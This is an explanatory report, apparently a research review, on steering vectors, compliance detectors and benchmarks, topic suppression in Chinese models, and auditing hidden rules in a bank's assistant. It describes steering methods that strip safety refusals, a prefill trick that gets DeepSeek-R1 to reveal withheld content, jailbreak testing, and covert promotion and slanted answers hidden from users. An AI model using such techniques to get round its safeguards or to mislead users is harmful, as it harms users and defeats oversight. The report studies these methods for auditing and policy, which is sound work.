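The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it on the other two. They also worked against three kinds of attack that the search had not included. Without the two limits, one model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 50 percentage points higher. The main tests covered traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking, so a vector for JSON or brand voice might be harder to repair.

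Ong and colleagues try to predict side effects before steering the model. Their software learns from ordinary replies how activations at one layer relate to those at a later layer, then uses probes to estimate what a steering vector would change at the later layer. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. This could help the bank decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace testing.

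The developer's safety tests offer little assurance here because they cover the model without the bank's vector. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release and again after any change to the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on. The bank would need to include jailbreaks in those tests, since several of Goyal and Daumé's vectors looked safe when tested only on plain harmful requests.

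## Tests of whether compliance detectors follow the written rule

The bank needs a detector to find replies that break its rules, whether or not it steers its assistant. A detector can be accurate without using the rule, for example by flagging anything that sounds like misconduct. Sadhu and colleagues found this rule blindness in every fast detector they tested, including one they designed, and their criticism of that one runs against their own interest. They list Lexsi Labs as their affiliation but don't say whether it sells compliance detectors.

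### High accuracy without the rule

The Internal Compliance Score (ICS) is a detector that takes the dot product of a difference-of-means direction and the activation at a text's last token. Its average AUROC was 0.939 with ten pairs of examples and 0.952 with all the training pairs.

The texts came from OmniCompliance, a public collection of cases under rules such as the GDPR and Reddit's content policy. Each case has a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as a fine. Sadhu and colleagues removed the outcomes because they revealed the answers. They then rebuilt the detector from scratch on altered versions of the texts.

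| Text given to the detector | Average AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule only | 0.563 |

The detector did no better with the rule than without it, but this doesn't show that it can't use a rule when it needs one. If a hospital emails patient records to a stranger, anyone can guess that the hospital has broken some rule, so even a perfect detector might do almost as well without seeing the rule.

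*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on four general-purpose language models with 7–70 billion parameters. The models judged 90–92% of cases correctly with the rule and 88–92% without it. Replacing the rule with one from another domain changed only 8–12% of verdicts.

The models did use the rule in some cases. From nearly 4,000 cases, the researchers selected those that each model judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it, which came to 94–187 per model. Replacing the rule changed 73–78% of these verdicts. This figure is high partly because the models had already misjudged these cases without the correct rule, and replacing the rule removes it. Changing "must" to "must not" tests more directly whether a model uses the rule's content, and it changed only 33–52% of verdicts, in smaller samples.

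The standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, so a model may never have received the relevant clause. In another test, the researchers supplied the full rule and told the models to quote the relevant clause first. No model improved significantly, and one got worse. Steering two of the models towards compliance didn't help either, but both already correctly judged about 92% of the cases that seemed not to depend on the rule, so they had little room to improve.

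### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

A fairer test needs cases that nobody can judge from the scenario alone. For example, one rule might require firms to delete customer data within 90 days, and another might require them to keep it for at least 90 days. A firm that deletes its data after 400 days breaks the first rule but follows the second, while a firm that deletes it after 30 days does the opposite.

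| Rule | Firm deletes after 400 days | Firm deletes after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete within 90 days" | Violation | Compliant |
| "Keep for at least 90 days" | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once in a violation and once in a compliant case, so neither predicts the verdict alone. Adding separate scores for the two doesn't help. Let the rules score r₁ and r₂ and the scenarios s₁ and s₂, and let the detector flag any total above t. To judge all four cases correctly, it needs

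r₁ + s₁ > t and r₂ + s₂ > t, but r₁ + s₂ ≤ t and r₂ + s₁ ≤ t.

The first two totals add up to more than 2t, and the last two add up to at most 2t. But both sums equal r₁ + r₂ + s₁ + s₂, so no choice of scores can work. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined the rule with the scenario in its activations.

Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such groups of four cases. In one group, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The two scenarios are a dormant retail account and a dormant institutional account, each with $2,500. A detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance.

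| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| ICS, calibrated on OmniCompliance | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, a guard model that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe refitted on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| LLM judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

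Random guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of groups. The two ordinary guard models never received the rule, so they could not succeed. The results for LPG and the judge are more informative because both received the rule. The judge was the same small Llama model in both rows, so the difference between its two results came from writing out its reasoning.

The figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from only 40 of the 200 groups and a single prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the share of groups the model got right is 59% to 85%. The result shows that a model can solve the task, but other reasoning models may not.

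The benchmark may also underestimate what probes can do. Every case requires comparing a number with a limit, but many business rules don't require such a comparison. Refitted probes performed at chance on a model with one billion parameters but reached 0.616 and 0.670 on two models with eight billion. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test the crossed cases on larger models, whose activations might contain more of the answer.

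### Citing the right clause

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tried to prevent this failure in LPG, a guard model that takes a list of rules and outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". The model does most of its reasoning in about ten internal steps instead of written text, which makes it roughly 11 times as fast as a similar model that writes its reasoning out.

Before building LPG, its developers tested other models by removing only the rule that a text violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version in 82%. DynaGuard, a guard model trained specifically to accept custom policies, did so in only 36%. Training a guard model on custom policies therefore doesn't ensure that its verdicts depend on them.

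Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test on LPG with 200 violations from the crossed benchmark, of which LPG flagged 182. It changed 44.5% of those verdicts to "safe" when the researchers removed the violated rule, but only 7.1% (13 verdicts) when they replaced the rule with its permissive counterpart. Yet LPG cited the position of the violated rule correctly in 91–95% of cases.

A guard model can find the right clause just by matching its subject to the scenario, but to apply the clause it has to work out what the clause permits. A log that cites the correct clause is therefore weak evidence that the clause determined the verdict. If the bank changed a prohibition to a permission, a guard model like LPG might keep blocking the same replies.

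### What compliance benchmarks measure

Many benchmarks don't reveal when a detector ignores the written rule, because even a crude detector can do well on them. Sadhu and colleagues ran simple word-counting classifiers on seven public compliance benchmarks. They judged four of the benchmarks unsuitable for testing a probe because these classifiers could solve them too easily.

| Benchmark | AUROC from word counts | Text the classifier used |
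|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | Conversation only |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | Document only |
| SafePyramid | Over 0.90 | Rule only |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | Rule and scenario |

The shortcut probably exists because the people or models writing the cases decide on the verdict first. Cases about violations then use different words from cases about compliance, even when the writer never mentions the verdict. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the shortcut remained because the documents differed in style.

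In the DynaBench result, the word counter was trained on other cases from the test set. When it was trained on the benchmark's separate training set instead, it did little better than chance. A vendor's detector trained on that separate set could therefore have reached its score without relying on word counts.

ICS narrowly failed a test that Sadhu and colleagues had set before running the experiments. To pass, it had to beat the best simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 OmniCompliance domains, but it did so in 11. The best baseline was usually a sentiment probe built from film reviews. This probe averaged an AUROC of 0.914 without using any compliance examples, presumably because descriptions of misconduct sound negative.

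Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case reversed ICS's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, but reversed only 3.4% of the word counter's verdicts. The probe uses the activation at the last token, so the final sentence has an outsized influence. Such a probe might miss many recommendations from an assistant that ends every reply with "This is not financial advice."

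A high score on a compliance benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a product unless the vendor also reports the score of a classifier that uses only word counts. A buyer can easily run the same comparison on its own test cases. If the word-count classifier does almost as well as the product, either the test is too easy or the product adds little.

### Benchmarks of custom policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is one of several benchmarks from that year built around an organisation's own rules. It has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the third rewrites the rules with invented concepts. A model has to list every rule the conversation violates, usually five to seven. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the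 list was exactly right.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Exceptions made the task much harder, especially for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model for written policies. Its performance mostly recovered when it received one rule at a time, along with the other rules that affected that rule. This supports CTGT's idea of selecting the relevant rules before checking a text, provided the software selects the right ones.

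Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high helped mainly with the harder policies. On a more lenient score, it added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts, but made little difference on policies with independent rules.

These percentages would be too pessimistic for a bank with three rules, since an answer counts as wrong if it makes a mistake on any of 30 rules. Both general-purpose models also now have successors. The word-count shortcut is another weakness, because a rule's wording often shows whether the conversation violates it. But the shortcut plainly didn't make the full task easy.

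In many of the errors with exceptions, a model applied an exception because one phrase seemed to trigger it, even though other details ruled it out. This mistake is easy to make with the bank's second rule. If a customer writes, "Your colleague said I'm in the group for the balanced fund", a judge might accept that as proof of a match.

Liu and colleagues tested chatbots rather than detectors, but they also found a problem with rules like this one. For seven of their nine models, the hardest policy combinations were those that required the chatbot to check a condition before giving information. Policy combinations may be common in practice. In 1,000 labelled cases from real chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these cases had about three times the error rate of the rest.

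Other benchmarks omit this difficulty or have little data. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) contains 225 requests to a technology company, and each forbidden request breaks only one of nine policies. *BARRED* (2026), a paper on training guard models for custom rules with synthetic data, draws on a benchmark with 278 rules, only two of which had at least 20 labelled dialogues, including at least one violation.

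### Detectors for one fixed rule

A detector that enforces one fixed rule may not need to receive the rule. It can learn the boundary from labelled examples, as Rakuten's detector for personal data does. The crossed benchmark is a poor test of such a detector, because it reverses a rule that the business has no plans to change. The results on OmniCompliance support using such a detector, since ICS worked just as well when the researchers built it without any rules.

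The detector then depends entirely on its examples. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models to separate obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were almost perfect, with AUROCs above 0.99. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, only one of which was harmful, such as spreading a malicious program versus analysing it during an authorised investigation.

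The AUROC fell to 0.70–0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests but also 69–99% of the harmless ones. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs, but the scores overlapped so much across pairs that no single threshold worked well.

Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models Schwarz tried it on. This supports training the bank's detector on pairs of similar texts, such as one that describes a fund and one that recommends it, although Schwarz studied safety rather than business rules.

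A fixed detector also becomes outdated when the rule changes, for example when the bank starts to offer targeted support, and this can't be seen from its scores. Adjustable categories and thresholds, like those in Wang and Li's guard model, don't solve this problem, because neither can be used to make an exception for matched customers.

### Passing hard cases to a reasoning model

The bank could also use a fast detector to decide which replies a slower model should check. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes using probes, which take little compute, as first filters for language models that check more closely. Kramár and colleagues cite one such combination that kept most of a language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

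This arrangement suits rule-blind detectors only if the first stage sends the right cases to the judge. Google's system sends only middling scores, which would work badly for the bank's second rule because a permitted recommendation to a matched customer could score too high to reach the judge. The bank should therefore let the probe clear replies but never block them, and send everything that resembles a recommendation to the judge. Schwarz's probes would be bad at making the final decision, but their high recall makes them suitable as a first filter.

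Suppose that 600 of the assistant's 10,000 daily replies are recommendations, of which 500 are permitted suggestions to matched customers and 100 break the rule. A probe that flags 95% of recommendations and 5% of other replies sends the judge 570 recommendations and 470 other replies, or 1,040 in total. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of both the permitted and the rule-breaking recommendations, it stops about 86 of the 95 violations it receives and wrongly blocks about 48 of the 475 permitted suggestions. The probe alone would have blocked all 475. The other five violations never reach the judge, so the system's recall cannot exceed the probe's.

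The conversation may not show whether the bank has matched the customer to a group, so ordinary software has to look up the customer's group and the approved, ready-made suggestion for it, and give both to the judge. The judge should rely on this record instead of anything the customer says about being matched. If the customer has no group, the exception can't apply, and the judge only has to decide whether the reply is a recommendation. If there is a group, the judge also has to check that the reply passes on the approved suggestion and recommends nothing else.

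The judge must finish before the customer receives the reply, so flagged replies, about a tenth of the total in this example, would arrive later than others. A bank that offers no targeted support could avoid the delay by using a fixed detector trained on close pairs, but the detector would make more wrong decisions.

The bank can test either system with its own crossed cases. It could choose one group of customers who are allowed to receive only the balanced fund suggestion and another who are allowed to receive only the bond fund suggestion, then pair each suggestion with a customer from each group. Each suggestion is then allowed for one customer and prohibited for the other, so a detector that doesn't use the customer records can do no better than chance.

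## Observed topic suppression and the charge of commercial censorship

The tools that stop a bank's assistant from recommending funds could also stop it from mentioning things its customers would want to know. But publicly documented cases of a business secretly steering a public model away from a topic are hard to find, and the closest ones don't appear to involve activations.

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reversed the change. Users could find the instruction because xAI makes Grok's system prompts public, but a steering vector with the same effect would not have appeared there.

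A later version, Grok 4, consulted Musk's views before answering some political and social questions, although its system prompt contained an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. According to The Decoder, the programmer Simon Willison attributes this to the model associating itself with xAI and xAI with Musk. If he is right, a model can favour its owner's views without anyone having set a rule.

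The shortage of clear cases is only weak evidence that businesses don't suppress topics for commercial reasons, because outsiders would find little trace of a well-hidden rule. Researchers have had much more to study in Chinese models, some of which avoid political subjects.

### Political suppression in Chinese models

Chinese regulations require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Such rules cover every provider in the country, so users can't avoid them by switching to a domestic competitor. The bank's rules cover only its own assistant. A model developer's rules fall in between, since they affect every business that builds on the model.

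A state can also shape the text that models learn from, which a single business rarely can. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on what remains after state censorship may be less likely to reflect the prohibited views. This can affect models whose makers don't prohibit those views themselves. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that compared American models' answers in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o.

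Chinese models also differ from one another. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) paired 32 questions that are sensitive in China with similar questions about the West, for example matching Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese topics 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. The gap for Amazon's Nova was 38 points, which Frank thinks may reflect its training data. An earlier run with only eight questions greatly overstated the gap for the Chinese model Kimi K2, putting it at 88 points instead of 9.

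*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) similarly found only limited evidence that Chinese models as a group have a distinctive pattern of political refusal, though their refusals depended on the domestic political context.

### What the models know but don't say

DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. *R1dacted* (2025) found that the model still censors political topics when people run it on their own machines, so at least part of the suppression is in the model, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

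Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, tested whether R1 lacked information about Tiananmen Square or withheld it. When they asked what happened at the protests, the model said it wasn't sure how to approach the question and offered to chat about maths instead. After they started its reasoning with the words "I know this," it described the protesters' demands, martial law and casualties estimated in the thousands.

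Rager and Bau also started the model's reasoning with a statement that it must avoid the following points, and let it complete the list. The English list included Tiananmen, Falun Gong and several independence movements, while the Chinese list included misconduct by the government and the Communist Party. Rager and Bau caution that they don't fully understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour. Because their opening words implied that a list existed, the model may have generated a plausible one instead of repeating a rule from its training.

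A follow-up, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), turned this into a systematic search for topics a model refuses to discuss. It found many political refusals even in a version of R1 marketed as uncensored.

### Directions for refusal and for skipped reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for the directions behind such behaviour. To find one for refusal, they sampled the openings of a model's replies to harmful and harmless requests. Each opening s scored 1 if it refused, −1 if it complied and 0 if it was unclear. A request's refusal score is the average over its possible openings, weighted by their probability:

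refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

If 80% of the openings are refusals and 20% comply, the score is 0.6. The software then averages the activations of refused requests, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and does the same for requests the model complied with. It measures both averages from a neutral point, the mean activation of requests with unclear scores. The direction is the difference between the two averages.

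To steer, the software first moves each activation to the neutral level along this direction and then adds a chosen amount:

h' = h − proj_v h + λv*

The length of v* equals the shift from neutral to full refusal. Suppose that the direction is (0, 1), the neutral level is 3 and full refusal is 2 above it. With λ = 1, the activations (3, 4) and (6, 2) become (3, 5) and (6, 5). With λ = −1, they become (3, 1) and (6, 1). So the operator's setting replaces the refusal tendency that the request originally produced.

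The table shows the average probability of refusal in four of the eight models, before and after steering, as estimated by a safety classifier.

| Model | Harmful requests, λ = −1 | Ordinary requests, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% → 11% | 1% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% → 6% | 1% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% → 6% | 1% → 47% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 66% → 7% | 1% → 69% |

With λ = 0, the probability of refusing harmful requests was about 50%. This direction doesn't separate political censorship from safety, so a business that used it to make a model more open would also make the model help with dangerous requests.

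Cyberey and Evans found a more specific sign of political suppression in three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These models ended their reasoning as soon as they had opened it for 60–75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, but for about 5% or less of harmful and harmless ones. For 33–44% of the sensitive prompts, they skipped the reasoning but gave an answer without any refusal phrase. Many of these answers followed the Chinese government's position.

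The model skips its reasoning if it starts with a double line break, but reasons if it starts with a single one. Cyberey and Evans therefore scored each prompt by the probability of a double break minus that of a single break, and used the scores to compute a "thought suppression" direction. Steering along this direction made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, and steering against it made the model reason. At a steering strength of λ = −1, the seven-billion-parameter model explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China.

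On Taiwan, the unsteered model repeated Beijing's One-China principle. With steering, it discussed the complexity of the issue at λ = −0.5 and called Taiwan an independent nation at λ = −1.5. Steering strength thus affected whether the model would discuss the dispute and which side it took, so "removing censorship" may be too neutral a description.

### CTGT's experiments

CTGT, which sells the Mentat product, reports a similar intervention on a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. According to VentureBeat, the original model answered 32% of 100 sensitive questions and the modified one answered 96%. CTGT said that the other 4% involved extremely explicit content and that accuracy didn't suffer. But the share of questions answered includes any answer, even a false or slanted one.

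In July 2026, CTGT published a study of whether censorship carries over in distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the main student started from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b. Gorlla's post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* describes 152 pairs of prompts, such as a prompt about China's Great Leap Forward paired with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese and other topics differed by 45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

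Several readers of the post found the result obvious, because the students had learned only financial tasks and their training data contained nothing sensitive about China. Gorlla replied that most companies distil for such narrow tasks, so the effect was worth measuring. Semafor reports that financial firms have hesitated to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they worry about how such a model would describe topics like risk in the Chinese property sector.

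The result doesn't show that distillation is generally safe. The Llama model in CTGT's earlier experiment was also an American model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, yet it answered only a third of the sensitive questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that the distilled model's forbidden topics differed substantially from the original Llama's, so the distilled model had probably learned some of its refusals from R1. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered two teacher models to change how they responded to harmful requests. The changes passed to student models even though the training data was harmless. A business that distils a steered model may therefore copy some of the steering's effects.

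### Lifting and imposing suppression with one vector

Cyberey and Evans point out that their method can weaken or strengthen censorship. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a paper from the company Multiverse Computing, tried both with a single vector on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering against the vector cut refusals of sensitive questions about China from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests. Two smaller models became much less safe, with refusals of harmful requests falling from 99% to 55% and from 98% to 78%.

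The researchers then reversed the vector's sign and asked the large model about world politics, including whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Refusals of these questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to block all political questions, the model refused most other questions too. The vector was made to lift Chinese government censorship, using political examples from datasets about China, but a company could reverse it as a crude way to keep a chatbot from discussing British health care.

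Steering can strongly affect a model's suppression of a narrow topic. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that refusals of questions about Tiananmen fell from 100% to 0% as steering strength increased. Tiananmen was the only one of 15 political categories that the model consistently refused before steering. When steering strengthened suppression instead, the model began refusing questions in other categories at different steering strengths.

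Lifting suppression is harder than imposing it in one respect, because a model must know the answer to give it correctly but can refuse without knowing it. Frank removed a political direction from four models, and three of them gave mostly or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, named the wrong event in 39% of answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%.

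Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the rule against discussing them. The strength of the intervention may also have contributed. Frank used removal steering with α from 2 to 20, although α = 1 removes the component along the direction completely. At α = 8, which ended Qwen3-8B's refusals, that component becomes −7 times its original value, so the model was steered strongly in the opposite direction.

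The two uses are also unequal in practice, because only someone who controls the running model can choose whether to add or subtract the steering vector. A user who downloads DeepSeek's weights can lift its suppression, but the bank's customers can't change a vector on the bank's servers.

### Refusals, omissions and slanted answers

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether an overdraft fee is fair and what to do about it. The assistant could suppress the subject in three ways.

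| Form | Reply | When the customer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't discuss complaints about fees." | Immediately |
| Silent omission | Explains the fee but not how to complain | Only if they already know about the complaints procedure |
| Slanted answer | Explains why the fee is reasonable and most customers accept it | Only if they compare it with another source |

A refusal doesn't always give the reason, but it at least tells the customer to look elsewhere. The other two look like complete answers.

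Frank's results suggest that Alibaba's models moved from refusals to slanted answers. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused four in 2025, and Qwen3.5-9B refused none in 2026. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda), the average score for answered questions rose from 4.83 to 5. The sample is tiny, an LLM judge assigned the scores, and two of the newer model's answers were short scripts that resembled refusals. Still, a test that counted only refusals would have rated the newer model more open.

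Suppression can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions asked in English but refused about a fifth of those asked in Chinese, so testing it only in English would have missed the suppression.

Experiments with advertising show that people are poor at detecting commercial influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either a chatbot or a search engine. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when the chatbot promoted those books, compared with 22.4% when the search engine placed them prominently. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected the promotion. Suppressing a topic differs from promoting a product, but it would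 presumably be even harder to detect, since an omission leaves nothing on the screen to question.

### The censorship argument and its replies

Whether a restriction counts as censorship or safety depends on the observer's values, as Cyberey and Evans note. The argument that commercial steering amounts to censorship has four premises:

1. The restriction is hidden from users.
2. It serves the business at their expense.
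3. They have no easy alternative.
4. It operates on a large scale.

If all four hold, the business controls what people can find out, much as a state censor does.

Companies can hide restrictions without steering. Customers rarely see a company's system prompt, and nobody can read a rule directly from a fine-tuned model's weights. A ban on steering would therefore leave most hidden rules in place. But steering can make a rule harder to expose. Users sometimes persuade a model to repeat its system prompt, which wouldn't reveal a rule applied through a steering vector because the vector contains no text. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor that steers more towards refusal for children than for business customers. A company could use the same set-up to apply different hidden rules to different customers, who would have trouble working out the rules by comparing answers.

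A company also has a right to limit its own assistant, even when users would prefer otherwise. Nobody expects a bank clerk to recommend a rival's mortgage, and the bank can reasonably apply the same limit to its software. But the company has no right to mislead users. Advertising law offers a precedent in a 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy, quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), under which promotional messages are deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking they are independent or impartial. On the same principle, a bank's assistant can favour the bank's products as long as customers know whose assistant it is. Labels may not be enough, though, because in the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, an explicit "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

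Most users have alternatives, such as another chatbot, a search engine or a consumer group. They may also be able to counter the influence themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. A prompt might not work as well against a steering vector, since Wu, Yu and colleagues found that suppression by steering survived jailbreaks that defeated written instructions. People also have to suspect something before they will try a prompt or ask elsewhere, so openness matters more than the number of competitors.

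Scale increases the harm of a restriction but doesn't make an acceptable one wrong. A leaflet that leaves out the complaints procedure also reaches every customer, and few people would call it censorship. If 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily questions are about disputed fees, a hidden omission affects about 36,500 conversations a year. The same omission by a developer could affect every bank that uses its model, and would leave customers with fewer real alternatives.

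### Three cases

An online shop's chatbot that declines to discuss politics is easy to defend. If it says that it can't help with the subject, the restriction isn't hidden, and customers lose almost nothing because they can discuss politics nearly anywhere else. The practical risk is over-blocking, since a steering vector against political topics might also stop the chatbot from answering a customer who needs to know whether a new tariff will raise the price of an order.

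The bank whose assistant omits fee complaints has a much weaker defence. It needn't publicise other customers' complaints, but a customer who asks how to dispute a charge needs to know about the complaints procedure and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers. Leaving these out saves the bank money at the customer's expense, and the customer has no reason to look further. Anthropic's rules for operators would forbid this, whether the bank used a steering vector or a prompt. Most of the objection would disappear if the assistant said it couldn't discuss complaints and gave a phone number for someone who could.

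A general assistant that plays down its maker's rivals could do more damage, because people consult it as a neutral source on many subjects. The evidence on whether current assistants favour their makers is mixed. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models respond more favourably to controversies about their own maker than to those about other companies. On a scale from −1 (complete bias against the maker) to 1 (complete bias towards it), xAI's models scored 0.15.

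*Value Leakage* (2026) looked for favouritism by showing models a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and varying which AI company the post tagged. The models estimated the probability that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. Tagging OpenAI didn't change the estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

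Even clear favouritism wouldn't prove that a company had set a rule. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company the researchers said had made them. A developer could therefore create a slant just by telling its model who built it. The user gets the same misleading comparison with or without a rule, but the developer bears more blame if it discovers the slant and keeps it because it helps sales.

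## What customers, users and regulators can inspect

The bank that buys the control from a vendor, the people who use the bank's assistant, and the bank's regulator might each want to judge a hidden rule. They would first need to find out which rule is in force and whether the software applied it to a given reply, but they see very different parts of the system.

### What each party would need to see

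The bank writes the rule, and the vendor turns it into something that can control the assistant, such as a policy graph, a probe with a threshold or a steering vector. The bank needs to see the vendor's version and know when each revision took effect. It also needs a record of what the software did to each reply, and a way to run the assistant without the control. If the vendor hosts the model, the bank has to get this access written into its contract.

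Users need much less information. A customer who asks how to dispute a fee needs to know that the assistant won't discuss the subject and who will, not a list of numbers. Anthropic's rules for operators protect her ability to find out that the assistant won't discuss it, but only on services built on Claude. Otherwise, users see only the replies, so the best they can do is rephrase the question, ask in another language or try another source.

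Customers, users and regulators could also ask the assistant whether anyone is steering it, but models rarely notice without special training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when a steering vector had been added, and the best model's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%. The training also made that model comply with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even when nobody was steering it.

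If a customer complains in December about a reply the bank's assistant gave in March, the regulator has to find out which model, rule and settings the bank was using in March. A saved transcript shows what the assistant said, but not what it would have said without the rule. The regulator can demand more information from the bank, but the bank can hand over only what it kept or what its vendor agrees to provide.

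### What an inspector can read and what needs a test

| Method | What an inspector can read | What only a test can show | How to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rule in words | Whether the model follows it | Delete the rule and ask again |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples, if the bank kept them | What the model learned from them | Run the earlier version of the model |
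| Guard model | Its verdicts and, in some models, the policy and the rule cited | Whether the rule determined the verdict | Submit the same text with a different rule |
| Probe | Its scores, threshold and training labels | What property the score tracks | Check the scores against staff judgements |
| Steering vector | Its numbers, layers, strength and source texts | What it does to replies | Set the strength to zero |

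A steering vector is the hardest of these to understand by reading. For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, it is a list of 5,376 numbers, and nobody can tell from the list whether it suppresses mentions of rival banks or of the complaints procedure. The texts used to build it are a better guide. If half are questions about fees and the other half are questions about mortgages, the vector probably relates to fees. But steering often changes behaviour that the texts don't cover, so reading them isn't enough to establish what the vector does.

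Although a vector is hard to interpret, it is easier to manage. At four bytes per number, this one takes up about 22 kilobytes, so the bank could keep every version it has used. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would show whether anyone had changed the vector. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model, so the bank can compare the model's behavior with and without steering.

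If a bank uses five steering vectors to enforce five rules, it can switch off one at a time, although the other four may then behave differently. If a single round of fine-tuning taught the model all five rules, the bank can go back to the earlier model, but it can't remove one rule and keep the other four.

Because a probe doesn't change replies by itself, the bank can also run a new one for a month without letting it block anything, and have staff check a sample of the replies it would have blocked. The sample should also include replies with low scores, or staff won't see the violations the probe misses.

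### What an audit trail proves

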